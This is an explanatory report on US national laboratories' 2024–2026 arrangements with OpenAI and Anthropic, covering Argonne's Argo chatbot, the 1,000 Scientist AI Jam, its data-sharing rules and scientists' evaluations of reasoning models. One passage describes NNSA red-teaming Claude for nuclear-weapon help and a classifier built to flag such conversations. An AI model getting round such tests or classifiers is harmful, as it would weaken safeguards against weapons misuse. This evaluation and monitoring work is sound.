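# Argonne and the 2025 Partnerships Between US National Laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic

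## What the laboratories agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Argonne's place in it

Argonne National Laboratory, in Lemont, Illinois, is one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its several thousand employees do basic and applied research in fields such as climate science, materials science and high-performance computing. The federal government funds the national laboratories, and contractors run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) but not Argonne.

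In 2024 and 2025 these laboratories adopted commercial AI from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both companies sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Much of the news in 2025 concerned reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and o3, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The companies do not publish the parameters of these models, so a laboratory cannot simply download one and must reach an agreement with the company or a reseller.

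In announcements at the time, "partnership" could mean a promise to supply a model, a service that staff could log in to, a one-day trial or, more rarely, a measured scientific result. A company could announce the promise long before the service existed, but Argonne's staff were using an OpenAI model a year before the laboratories and OpenAI announced an agreement.

### Argo

*Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) reports that Argonne's IT group opened a chatbot called Argo to the whole laboratory in January 2024. A seminar notice from Argonne National Laboratory (2025) dates the launch to December 2023, but the later date is probably the general release. Argo ran on a private instance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not a frontier model at the time because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

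Staff could type questions into a web page, as with ChatGPT, or have their own programs call the model. They needed a laboratory login and, if they were off site, a secure connection. Argonne intended the service for work only. Argo did not store questions or answers, or pass them to OpenAI or any other outside company. Anyone who wanted to keep a conversation had to copy or download it before disconnecting. Argonne did log who used the service, when, with which model and settings, and the length of each question and answer.

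The privacy rules were the main reason for having Argo. Argonne National Laboratory's *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory* points out that its employees handle unpublished results, controlled unclassified documents and proprietary information. The laboratory therefore presented Argo as a safer alternative to ChatGPT. insideHPC's *How GenAI Is Changing Work at a National Lab* (2025) adds that Argo was the first internal generative AI interface at any national laboratory, but its wording follows Argonne's article almost exactly, so this is the laboratory's claim and not an independent finding.

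Argonne added GPT-4 Turbo after August 2024, when Wagman and colleagues had finished collecting their usage data. By October 2025 Matthew Dearing, one of the three researchers and the technical lead for Argonne's AI initiative, was presenting Argo as a general service for the laboratory. Argo now had a gateway that let staff build their own applications on the models. The notice for Dearing's talk lists "rapidly evolving model vendors" among the difficulties of running the service.

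### The January 2025 agreement and Venado

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced that it had signed an agreement with "the U.S. National Laboratories". The commitment in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) was much narrower than that phrase suggests. OpenAI, working with Microsoft, would put o1 or another model of the same series on Venado, an Nvidia-powered supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. OpenAI announced the agreement at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, the company was presenting the deal as part of its effort to work with that administration.

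The agreement gave Venado only to the three NNSA laboratories, so Argonne's researchers had no share in it. The figure of approximately 15,000 scientists, which OpenAI gave just before describing the Venado plan, counts scientists across the national laboratories, not the number who would get the model.

Most of them could hardly have used it anyway, because Venado was going to move to a secure, classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said so on the same day, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention the move. OpenAI began its list of uses with basic science and the treatment of disease, then covered nuclear security in a separate paragraph, while Los Alamos gave national security research as the purpose in its first sentence.

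Service had begun by 28 August, about seven months later, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to the classified network earlier in the year and was now running o3. The model's name comes from Los Alamos, as a nearly identical release from NNSA (2025) mentions only OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models". Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which join an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, and it ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers at the time. Its new work was to include studies of how plutonium ages and of guardrails against biological threats.

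Both August releases highlight breakthroughs in materials science, in DNA and disease treatment, and in the resilience of the energy grid. These date from Venado's first year, when it was used for open science, and neither release attributes them to an OpenAI model. Los Alamos was announcing a deployment in August, and neither release reports any results obtained with o3. The laboratory said it had always planned to move Venado to secure work, and that a different machine, due in 2026, would serve basic research. Much of the open science on OpenAI's January list therefore had little to do with Venado's later work.

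OpenAI treated nuclear security as a special case. It called this use "highly consequential" and promised "careful and selective review of use cases", along with advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. It did not say who would do the review, what standard a use had to meet, or whether the company could refuse one. The August releases do not discuss the subject further. Because the model is on a classified network, outsiders are unlikely to learn how the review works.

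### Anthropic's work with NNSA, and its entry into the AI Jam

Anthropic's work with DOE began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started to "red-team" Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it give help that somebody could use to develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic says that it was the first frontier AI company to have a model evaluated with NNSA and the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment. Amazon Web Services helped to prepare the model for government use. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and later covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings. The tests did not provide Claude to laboratory scientists for their research.

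The collaboration led to one public product, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* covered on 21 August 2025. NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically, and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. NNSA then checked the labels, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

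Anthropic reports that in that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas conversations about nuclear matters of any kind are rare in real traffic. The absence of false alarms on a fairly small set of harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in use, and Anthropic did find some. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

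The relationship began to include scientific use with the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session (the AI Jam), a one-day trial at nine laboratories on 28 February 2025. Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. OpenAI also took part, though neither company's announcement named the other. An update to FedScoop's *With ‘AI Jam,’ Anthropic, OpenAI pursue work at US national labs* notes that OpenAI and other companies were part of the program. Argonne had a leading role. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* credits Rick Stevens, an associate director of the laboratory, with having "anchored" the event. Taking part did not commit any laboratory to buying anything.

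Livermore went further with Anthropic in 2025. FedScoop reported that the company made Claude for Enterprise available to the laboratory's entire staff, after a pilot and a March event that introduced thousands of its scientists to the technology. Of Anthropic's arrangements with the laboratories, this is the closest to Argo, although Claude for Enterprise was Anthropic's commercial product and Argo was an interface that Argonne ran itself.

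### The December 2025 agreements and the Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the two dozen partners that joined the following month, along with Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

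OpenAI announced a memorandum of understanding with DOE on 18 December. It set up a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, with fusion energy as one possible area. Specific projects would need further agreements. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) names no new model, machine or group of users.

Anthropic called its arrangement a "multi-year partnership" that could affect work at all 17 laboratories, but it described the details more tentatively. It said it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents (models that take actions) and software to connect Claude to scientific instruments. It also referred to "potential future arrangements". At the end of 2025, both companies had a general understanding with DOE that could extend to Argonne, but neither had announced that it would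 supply Argonne with models under that understanding.

The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop terms that forbid using it for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Agencies already using it had six months to phase it out. The order affected several DOE laboratories. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Livermore and in use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. FedScoop found that Idaho National Laboratory was piloting it for coding and other tasks.

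On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) halted the ban by barring the agencies in the case from enforcing the president's directive. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, restored Anthropic to its pre-ban position. SiliconANGLE has since reported a ruling in the company's favor. It is unclear whether any DOE laboratory stopped using Claude in the four weeks between the directive and the injunction.

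By autumn 2026 both companies were contributing to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which was set up that February to bring companies and researchers together in working groups. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion to it in AI tools and computing credits. OpenAI's share was $200 million, behind $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from the chipmaker AMD. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives no amount for Anthropic's contribution. The totals presumably value the tools and credits at the companies' own prices. It is not yet known how much of this will reach Argonne.

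### Whether Argonne signed a contract of its own

No contract that Argonne itself signed with OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 can be found. OpenAI's timeline of its work with the laboratories, from July 2024 to the AI Jam, names Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, but mentions Argonne only as one of the nine laboratories at the trial. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the nuclear classifier and the Livermore deployment as examples of its past DOE projects. An unannounced purchase remains possible. Argo must depend on some purchase of access, because OpenAI never released GPT-3.5 Turbo for download, but buying access to a model is much more ordinary than a research partnership.

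Argonne's only lab-wide AI deal to become public in 2025 was with an intermediary, Ask Sage, which sells a generative AI platform to government and business. On 11 August, Ask Sage (2025) announced in a press release that Argonne had adopted the platform as its "preferred, lab-wide AI solution". The platform lets a laboratory use commercial and open-source models from several developers through a single supplier. "Preferred" is the company's word, and two months later Argonne was still presenting Argo as its own generative AI platform, with growing use among scientists and operations staff.

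## How the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session worked and who may use its data

At the AI Jam on 28 February 2025, scientists gave their own research problems to commercial reasoning models and recorded what happened. The nine hosts were Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Livermore, Brookhaven, Berkeley, Idaho, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Pacific Northwest. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) described the expected results as a "first-pass proxy", or rough early estimate, for what such models might do for science. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *National labs, industry host 'jam session' to test AI models* adds a longer-term aim to lay the groundwork for benchmark problems, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

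Accounts differ on who organized the event. The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic* reported that OpenAI organized it as part of the collaboration announced a month earlier. But Argonne had opened registration on 17 January, almost two weeks before OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories, and its event page presents the laboratories as the conveners. OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) uses the phrase "together, we organized", which is probably the fairest description.

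### Who took part, and with which models

Participants had to work for a DOE laboratory, attend in person, know a scientific or technical field in depth and have used generative AI before. They had to bring prepared research questions that did not involve confidential or sensitive information, so the session could reveal little about classified work, although national security was one of its stated subjects. Participants also had to record the models' answers and share them for evaluating and training models.

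People could work alone or in teams of two or three. Argonne recommended small teams so that nobody got stuck and colleagues could help observe how the models performed. Teams had to agree on a problem before the session. These conditions made good use of the short time, but they also favored people already interested in AI, so the participants were not representative of laboratory staff.

OpenAI prepared participants with two 45-minute webinars, on 6 and 20 February, which covered the technology and how to structure a research question for it. Berkeley Lab listed one Anthropic training session, on 25 February, three days before the event.

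The choice of models also varied by site. Plata and Yazak report in *It's Time to Jam* that scientists at Brookhaven used OpenAI's o1 pro and o3-mini-high (o3-mini set to reason for longer), and that Anthropic offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet to "several labs" rather than all nine. Los Alamos was one of the sites with both companies' models, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). At Berkeley, OpenAI gave the opening instructions, and anyone who wanted to use Claude had to follow separate documents. Participants could also bring other AI tools if they added the full record of those runs to their notes. Because access and training were so uneven, even a complete set of results would be a poor basis for ranking OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

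Argonne hosted 280 participants. It ran the registration site for its own sessions and published the rules for the event's data on that site. Its associate director Rick Stevens, who had a leading role in the event, was a co-author of Argonne's method for evaluating AI research assistants. The laboratory had also held a smaller session of the same kind in November 2024.

### How many people came, and how much they asked

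OpenAI, Argonne and Berkeley Lab put the total attendance at 1,500, while Plata and Yazak say it was more than 1,600. The Hill reported "nearly 1,000" on the day, a figure that may have been influenced by the event's name.

The published site counts don't show which total is correct. Argonne had 280 people, Berkeley about 200, Brookhaven more than 120, and Los Alamos nearly 250, including almost 50 from Sandia. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) reports more than 100. These add up to roughly 950, which leaves between 550 and 650 for Idaho, Livermore, Oak Ridge and Princeton together, so either total is plausible.

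OpenAI also counted more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts. That is about five prompts per question and, with 1,500 people, about 13 prompts per person. Berkeley scheduled five and a half hours for work with the models, followed by an hour for writing up. Thirteen prompts over five and a half hours is about one every 25 minutes.

The average number of prompts per person understates how quickly teams worked. If everybody had worked in threes, each team would have sent 40 prompts, or one every eight minutes. OpenAI's count probably also excludes prompts to Claude, because its summary of the day mentions only its own models. The average also doesn't describe people such as Paul Baity, a Brookhaven researcher who spent most of the day troubleshooting a single piece of simulation code.

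### What such a short exchange can test

With five prompts, a specialist can pose a problem, read the answer, point out an error and see whether the model corrects it. The specialist can learn a good deal from that about whether the model knows a field's literature or can draft usable code. Five prompts can even be enough for a hard problem. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes Argonne's method for evaluating AI models as research assistants. In one experiment, researchers asked models to design a way to save a language model's state during training without slowing it down. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight, and the later o1-preview, used through Argo, needed one.

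That problem had a published solution, however, so the researchers could recognize the insight when it appeared. Some participants in the AI Jam brought unsolved problems. An answer to such a problem may look convincing at first and then fail in an experiment, or code may run on a small example and break on real data. Participants also could not learn in one day how often a model would give the same answer again. The event had no comparison group working on the same problems without AI, so it could not measure how much the models sped up research.

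Close evaluation is also slow. Cappello and colleagues report that two researchers needed five to six hours to analyze and compare models on a specific task. A pair at the AI Jam had about that long for all its questions and also had to learn the tools.

After Argonne's November session, Cappello and colleagues concluded that a few overall ratings could not show why a model was weak. They recommended detailed notes on individual prompts and answers, which they thought practical at specially organized sessions. The AI Jam asked participants to keep this kind of record, though how thoroughly they did so is unknown. The event's lasting scientific value therefore depends heavily on the records and on who can study them.

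### From a scientist's notes to the approved corpus

Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) sets out the "Rules of Engagement" for these records. Berkeley required its own applicants to read rules of the same name. The records pass through three reviews:

1. **The user's review.** Participants collect their prompts, the models' outputs, and their own observations and analysis as readable text. They decide what to share, although the organizers encourage them to share as much as possible. They may remove anything they entered by mistake, such as sensitive information or details that identify them. The collection does not link participants' identities to particular entries.
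2. **The laboratory's review.** The laboratories combine the records from all the sites. Their leaders then look for sensitive or inappropriate material, with the help of technical tools. They have to consider combinations of entries as well as single ones, because several harmless facts can disclose something sensitive when put together. The participants, the participating laboratories and the AI companies all receive the resulting version.
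3. **The AI company's review.** Each company examines the sessions that used its own technology and flags items for removal or redaction. The result is the approved corpus.

The companies receive the records before doing their own review, so the laboratory's review is the last chance to keep sensitive material from reaching OpenAI or Anthropic through the shared collection. The companies' review mainly affects what other people can study later.

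The rules specify grounds for the laboratory's review but not for the company's. They do not cover whether a company may flag an answer merely because it is embarrassing, or whether a laboratory can refuse the request. There is no evidence that either company has removed an unflattering result, but outsiders have no way to check. The rules also do not cover any logs the companies kept on their own systems when participants prompted the models.

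### Training, sharing and publication

The participating laboratories and companies may use the approved corpus for research and to develop, train and evaluate models. As written, the permission covers the whole corpus, so OpenAI could train on scientists' conversations with Claude, and Anthropic on their conversations with o3-mini. Argonne could use both for AuroraGPT, its project to build and evaluate language models for science. It is not publicly known whether any of them has done so.

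OpenAI said that scientists' feedback from the event would improve future AI systems, and Anthropic said that the insights would help it improve Claude. Argo, by contrast, does not pass its users' questions and answers to OpenAI.

The laboratories may add to the corpus and share it with participants in later AI Jams, including any new AI companies that join. Nobody else may receive it, including university researchers, independent evaluators, the public and any AI company that has not taken part.

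The participating laboratories and companies must review publications that draw on the approved corpus, apparently for a limited period, but the rules left the number of months "to be determined". The rules do not specify whether a reviewer can block a paper or only comment on it. Authors must also cite the AI Jam and credit the laboratories.

External publications also may not connect results with specific models unless every participating AI company agrees, case by case. Anthropic could therefore prevent a laboratory from publishing a result that names OpenAI's o3-mini, even if OpenAI agreed. A paper could report that "a reasoning model" had solved a certain share of problems, but a laboratory choosing which model to buy could not tell which one was tested. Other researchers could not repeat the test properly either, since models differ and change quickly.

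The rule can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the AI Jam was not a controlled comparison, so a named ranking would have been misleading. But a blanket veto also applies to careful results published with the right warnings. The laboratories did name models in their news articles, and Plata and Yazak describe mistakes that scientists found while using OpenAI's models. Either the companies agreed to this or the laboratories did not regard news articles as publications of results.

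### How open evaluations handle the same kind of data

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a very different system, a public website developed mainly at Yale University and the Allen Institute for AI, where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. The site finds 30 relevant passages from papers and gives them to two randomly chosen models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the researcher votes for the better answer or marks them as tied or both bad.

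The site turns the votes into a ranking by estimating a strength, β, for each model. The probability that model A beats model B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning, and the stronger model's chance rises with the gap in strength. By January 2026 the site covered 47 named models and had 20,832 votes, which Zhao and colleagues have released publicly. Anyone can use the votes to recalculate the ranking or look for questions on which a particular model does badly.

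*SciArena* is narrower than the AI Jam because it covers only questions about the literature, while scientists at the laboratories could also ask for code, experimental plans and data analysis. Researchers vote for the answer they prefer, so a fluent wrong answer can win. But outsiders can use its names and data to find such faults, which they cannot do with the AI Jam.

The Allen Institute has also published something closer to the approved corpus. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released anonymized records of more than 200,000 queries to two of its research tools. DOE laboratories have more reason for caution, since a foreign government might learn something from thousands of questions from their scientists. But participants had agreed to avoid sensitive topics, and the laboratories were already reviewing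 every entry before giving it to private companies. The laboratories could at least have considered releasing a selected sample.

### The later sessions that the laboratories promised

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory called the AI Jam the first of several planned events, and Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* said that future sessions would "feature models from different AI companies". There is no public sign that a second session has taken place. When OpenAI reviewed its work with the laboratories in December 2025, it mentioned only the February session.

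Smaller or different events followed. In March 2025, about 3,200 Livermore employees tried Claude at aiEDGE for Innovation Day, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025). That was more than twice the attendance of the AI Jam, but the event involved only one laboratory and one company.

Oak Ridge held an event closer to the original format on 1 May, when 14 teams spent a day applying ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and other models to nuclear energy problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes each team's work, including failures, and often names the model the team used. A DOE laboratory could evidently publish such detail when the AI Jam's rules did not apply.

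The laboratories also gained access to Google's models in other ways. In June, Argonne sent staff to a two-day hackathon in Washington, where about 50 people tried Gemini and other Google tools. CleanTechnica's *NREL & Google Host Artificial Intelligence Hackathon To Tackle Data Center Energy Challenges* (2025) names Google and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory as the hosts. Google DeepMind later offered its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents built on Gemini, to scientists at all 17 laboratories under the Genesis Mission. Brookhaven National Laboratory carried the announcement.

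The closest event to another multi-company session was a clinic on 10 July 2026 for students and staff from eight DOE laboratories and sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD on the industry panel, but does not list Argonne among the participating laboratories. The clinic taught people to use AI agents and was not intended to evaluate models.

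Under the rules, another AI company can get access to the approved corpus only by joining a later AI Jam. Unless the laboratories hold one or change the rules, OpenAI and Anthropic will remain the only AI companies allowed to use it.

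## What scientists found when they tried the models

Outsiders cannot study the approved corpus, so most of the public evidence on how well the models worked comes from elsewhere. Nearly all of it concerns models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between mid-2024 and April 2025. These models are much less capable than the best current ones, so their failures are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

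### Ratings of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and a group led from Los Alamos and the University of Michigan began testing it the next day. Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, asked almost twenty researchers to choose a serious technical problem and gave them five and a half days to work on it with the model. The researchers covered 16 problems and scored each from 1 to 5 for novelty, productivity, quality of the solution, the model's strength as a colleague and the importance of access to it.

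The scientists rated 80% of the solutions acceptable or better and 40% strong or better. Most found the solutions only modestly novel and compared the model to a master's or PhD student. Pruet and colleagues caution that the study was not rigorous, and the accounts of individual projects are probably more useful than the scores. One researcher applied Erwin Schrödinger's 1920 geometry of color to a modern color space in two days, and estimated that the work would have taken two weeks without AI. Another tried to reproduce a control theory result from their own thesis, but the model made critical errors about stability and kept returning to wrong solutions.

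In a fusion project, a researcher asked o1-preview and GPT-4o to design a fuel capsule that would produce many neutrons when compressed by lasers. The researcher simulated each design and told the model how many neutrons the design had produced. In about ten simulations each, both models reached roughly 10¹⁶ neutrons. The researcher had previously used Bayesian optimization, an older statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next trial, and had reached about 10¹⁷ early in that search and well over 10¹⁸ later. The models' explanations sounded expert but were sometimes backwards. For example, o1-preview claimed that extra X-ray emission would reduce early heating of the fuel, when it would increase that heating. The researcher worried that people who know more about AI than about physics would miss such errors, especially when working fast.

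Argonne ran a larger exercise on 1 November 2024. Participants recorded 180 conversations with o1-preview through Argo and rated them on five similar criteria, with results that Cappello and colleagues published the following February:

| Criterion | Rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of access | Very important or critical | 82% |
| Productivity | Noticeable gains | 59% |
| Strength as a colleague | Like a PhD student or postdoc | 51% |
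| Quality of the solution | Strong or exceptional | 50% |
| Novelty | Notable | 21% |

The paper appears to swap the labels for productivity and strength, but the Los Alamos scale makes the intended meaning fairly clear.

The 82% figure may partly be a forecast about later models. The Los Alamos version of the question told researchers to include the improvements they expected over the next few years, and Argonne may have kept that wording. The productivity ratings are impressions, since nobody timed the same work without AI. Still, the low score for novelty suggests that participants were not giving high marks to everything. They wanted the tool even though they seldom thought its ideas were new, which makes sense if they valued it mainly for coding, algebra and reading the literature.

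The same model looked much weaker on SciCode, a benchmark of 80 research coding problems written by scientists. *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks* (Madireddy, 2025) reports that o1-preview solved only 7.7% of the main problems. Each main problem is divided into smaller ones, and the model has to write a function for each and combine them into a working program. SciCode's main score gives no credit for a program that almost works. The participants at Argonne, by contrast, chose their own questions, could correct the model along the way, and could give a high rating to a useful but incomplete solution.

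In July 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on a knowledge test of 4,425 multiple-choice astronomy questions. A year later, Madireddy considered the test almost or probably saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too high to show which model was better.

In Argonne's test on saving a language model's state, GPT-4o needed five prompts and o1-preview needed one. Some of that difference may be due to the prepared instruction about scientific work that o1-preview started with, and one problem is very little evidence for a general improvement.

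### AI models as judges

Human evaluation is too slow for thousands of conversations, so Argonne tried using other models as evaluators. In a second analysis of the November session, Cappello and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to judge o1-preview's answers in 125 of the transcripts on 29 criteria. They used the judgments to list o1-preview's strengths and weaknesses, aiming to supply the detail that five overall ratings lacked.

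They call the analysis a proof of concept. Llama 3.3 was generally weaker at reasoning than o1-preview, so it could easily have accepted a subtle physics mistake or marked down a correct but unusual argument. Its list is best used to decide which transcripts a human expert should read first.

A model may be able to catch errors it would make itself. In slides from September 2025, Cappello and colleagues describe asking several systems how many times the letter g appears in "strawberry". Llama 4 and the AI search service Perplexity both answered one. When the researchers asked Perplexity to review Llama 4's answer, it correctly found no g in the word. A new derivation is harder to check than the spelling of a word, and checking it may be as hard as producing it.

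Argonne used the same approach on the AI Jam's records. According to Madireddy's slides, there were more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 assessed responses, including 720 problems and 2,500 prompts from Argonne. The problems included debugging parallel code, battery design, cancer mechanisms and experiments to detect dark matter. An AI judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 on a range of skills, and the results held up when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o1 as the judge.

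The scores are therefore less likely to depend on the quirks of one judge. However, both judges came from OpenAI, as did many of the models they graded, so they may miss the same errors. The scores are averages over the whole corpus and do not give separate results for o3-mini and Claude.

The totals are also smaller than the 4,000 questions and 20,000 prompts that OpenAI counted. Participants contributed voluntarily, which probably explains much of the gap. If people who got nothing useful were less likely to hand in their notes, the scores will be too high.

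### What participants in the AI Jam reported

The most detailed accounts of the day come from the laboratories' own news offices, which chose whom to quote and were writing about a partnership their laboratories wanted to promote.

Russell Bent, an applied mathematician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had one of the clearest successes. He wanted code to model the flow of natural gas through pipelines, and he had existing versions to compare it with. He told the laboratory that the AI model correctly identified many of the formulations in the literature and then wrote code that could go directly into the codebase. Los Alamos offered both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not report which one he used. His colleague Kipton Barros found such models valuable for learning about unfamiliar fields but still had concerns about their reliability.

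The accounts from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are more enthusiastic and less specific. Bob Runkle, a division director who had been unimpressed by earlier AI tools, was stunned by the quality of the information he got. Nancy Washton, a chemist who helps run the laboratory's AI literacy work, said she could do "five times as much" with AI. She was describing her own experience, not a measurement from that day.

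Brookhaven's scientists, who used o3-mini-high and o1 pro, had mixed results. Paul Baity asked for code to add a new kind of particle to a physics simulation. The model quickly defined the particle but gave it the wrong spin, then failed to identify which of the program's other files should use the definition. After many hours of troubleshooting, Baity had working code by the end of the day. He told Plata and Yazak that for moderately complex code, writing the prompts probably takes as long as doing the work.

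Kuan-Chieh Hsu did not get the new solutions he wanted for a computing performance problem, though he had given the model no data. He thought it did very well at collecting and summarizing information. Chuntian Cao tried to improve a simulation of how water scatters X-rays. The model explained the usual method and produced standard values that matched the databases, but it did not solve the new part of the problem, which had little earlier research. Milinda Abeykoon left with an early script for predicting diffraction data at different detector distances. The script still needed testing on real data.

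The failures Brookhaven reported are more informative than the praise from other laboratories, because a news office has little reason to invent failures. They are also consistent with Bent's success, since his problem had published formulations for the model to draw on and an existing answer to check against, while Cao's had neither. These accounts are not evidence that the models worked better at Los Alamos than at Brookhaven, because the scientists brought different problems and the news offices may have asked different questions.

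### Fourteen teams on nuclear energy

Oak Ridge's nuclear energy workshop of 1 May 2025 produced a much fuller record. It was separate from the AI Jam, and Oak Ridge's own research program paid for it. The models that Almeldein and colleagues name include GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Grok.

The models were most useful for planning. One team wanted to design an AI model to help control a fusion reactor. Its members gave GPT-4.5 their notes and areas of expertise, and it divided the project into tasks. They worked on these separately for two to three hours and had a concept paper by the end of the day. They had not started the implementation, which would need at least tens of thousands of node-hours on a supercomputer (a node-hour is one of the machine's linked computers running for one hour). For another team, a model produced a complete experimental program for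 advanced reactors, with a budget, but it lacked technical detail.

No team got code that was ready for real use. A team studying pressurized water reactors could not get working input files for export-controlled simulation software, probably because the models had few public examples to learn from. In a day, another team built a model that predicted material damage from sound and strain measurements and accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data (R² ≥ 0.90), but the team had trouble generating Python code and the result still needed extensive validation.

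Some errors were obvious to specialists. A team working on fusion materials asked how to remove heat from a reactor and got the correct equation but a coolant speed of 50,000 meters per second, more than four times the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity. ChatGPT also wrote the team a white paper with made-up citations.

Other errors were harder to spot. One team asked a model how to turn laser scans of a building into geometry for radiation simulations, and it outlined a plausible approach. The researchers had already tried that approach and discarded it because it failed on data outside the public domain. A newcomer to the field could have spent weeks finding this out.

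Participants nevertheless broadly agreed that reasoning models could become an invaluable tool for fusion and fission research, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL hosts workshop to explore the use of AI in nuclear energy*. Their own results support a more limited claim, that the models can help in the early stages of a project, when a wrong suggestion does little harm and an expert is there to reject it.

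### A solved problem in physics

The best evidence that a model contributed to new science at or soon after the AI Jam comes from Weiguo Yin, a theoretical physicist at Brookhaven. In *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions* (2025), Yin solved a problem about magnetism with the help of o3-mini-high.

The Potts model describes atoms whose spins (tiny magnetic moments) can each take one of q states. In Yin's version, the atoms form a chain. Spins in the same state interact with strength J₁ if they are neighbors and J₂ if they are one place further apart. Sometimes no arrangement satisfies all of these interactions, and physicists call such a system frustrated. Physicists solved the case of q = 2, known as the Ising model, decades ago, but had no exact solution for three or more states.

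The usual method is to write down a transfer matrix, a table of numbers that gives the weight of each possible step along the chain. Each new spin interacts with the previous two, so the table has a row and a column for every pair of states, which makes it q² × q², or 9 × 9 for q = 3. In a very long chain, only the largest eigenvalue, λ, matters. Each added spin multiplies the total weight of all the arrangements by λ, and physicists can calculate the chain's energy and entropy from λ.

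Yin first tested o3-mini-high at the AI Jam on mathematics from one of his unpublished papers. The model gave an equivalent but more elegant form of one critical equation, which persuaded him that it was doing its own mathematics. He then led it step by step through the q = 3 case. The model made quite a few errors, which Yin had to catch, but the exchange produced a way to use the chain's symmetry to reduce the 9 × 9 matrix to a 2 × 2 one. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* reports that this took one day. Yin's paper describes it as something the AI Jam test inspired him to try, so he may not have done it on the same day as the test.

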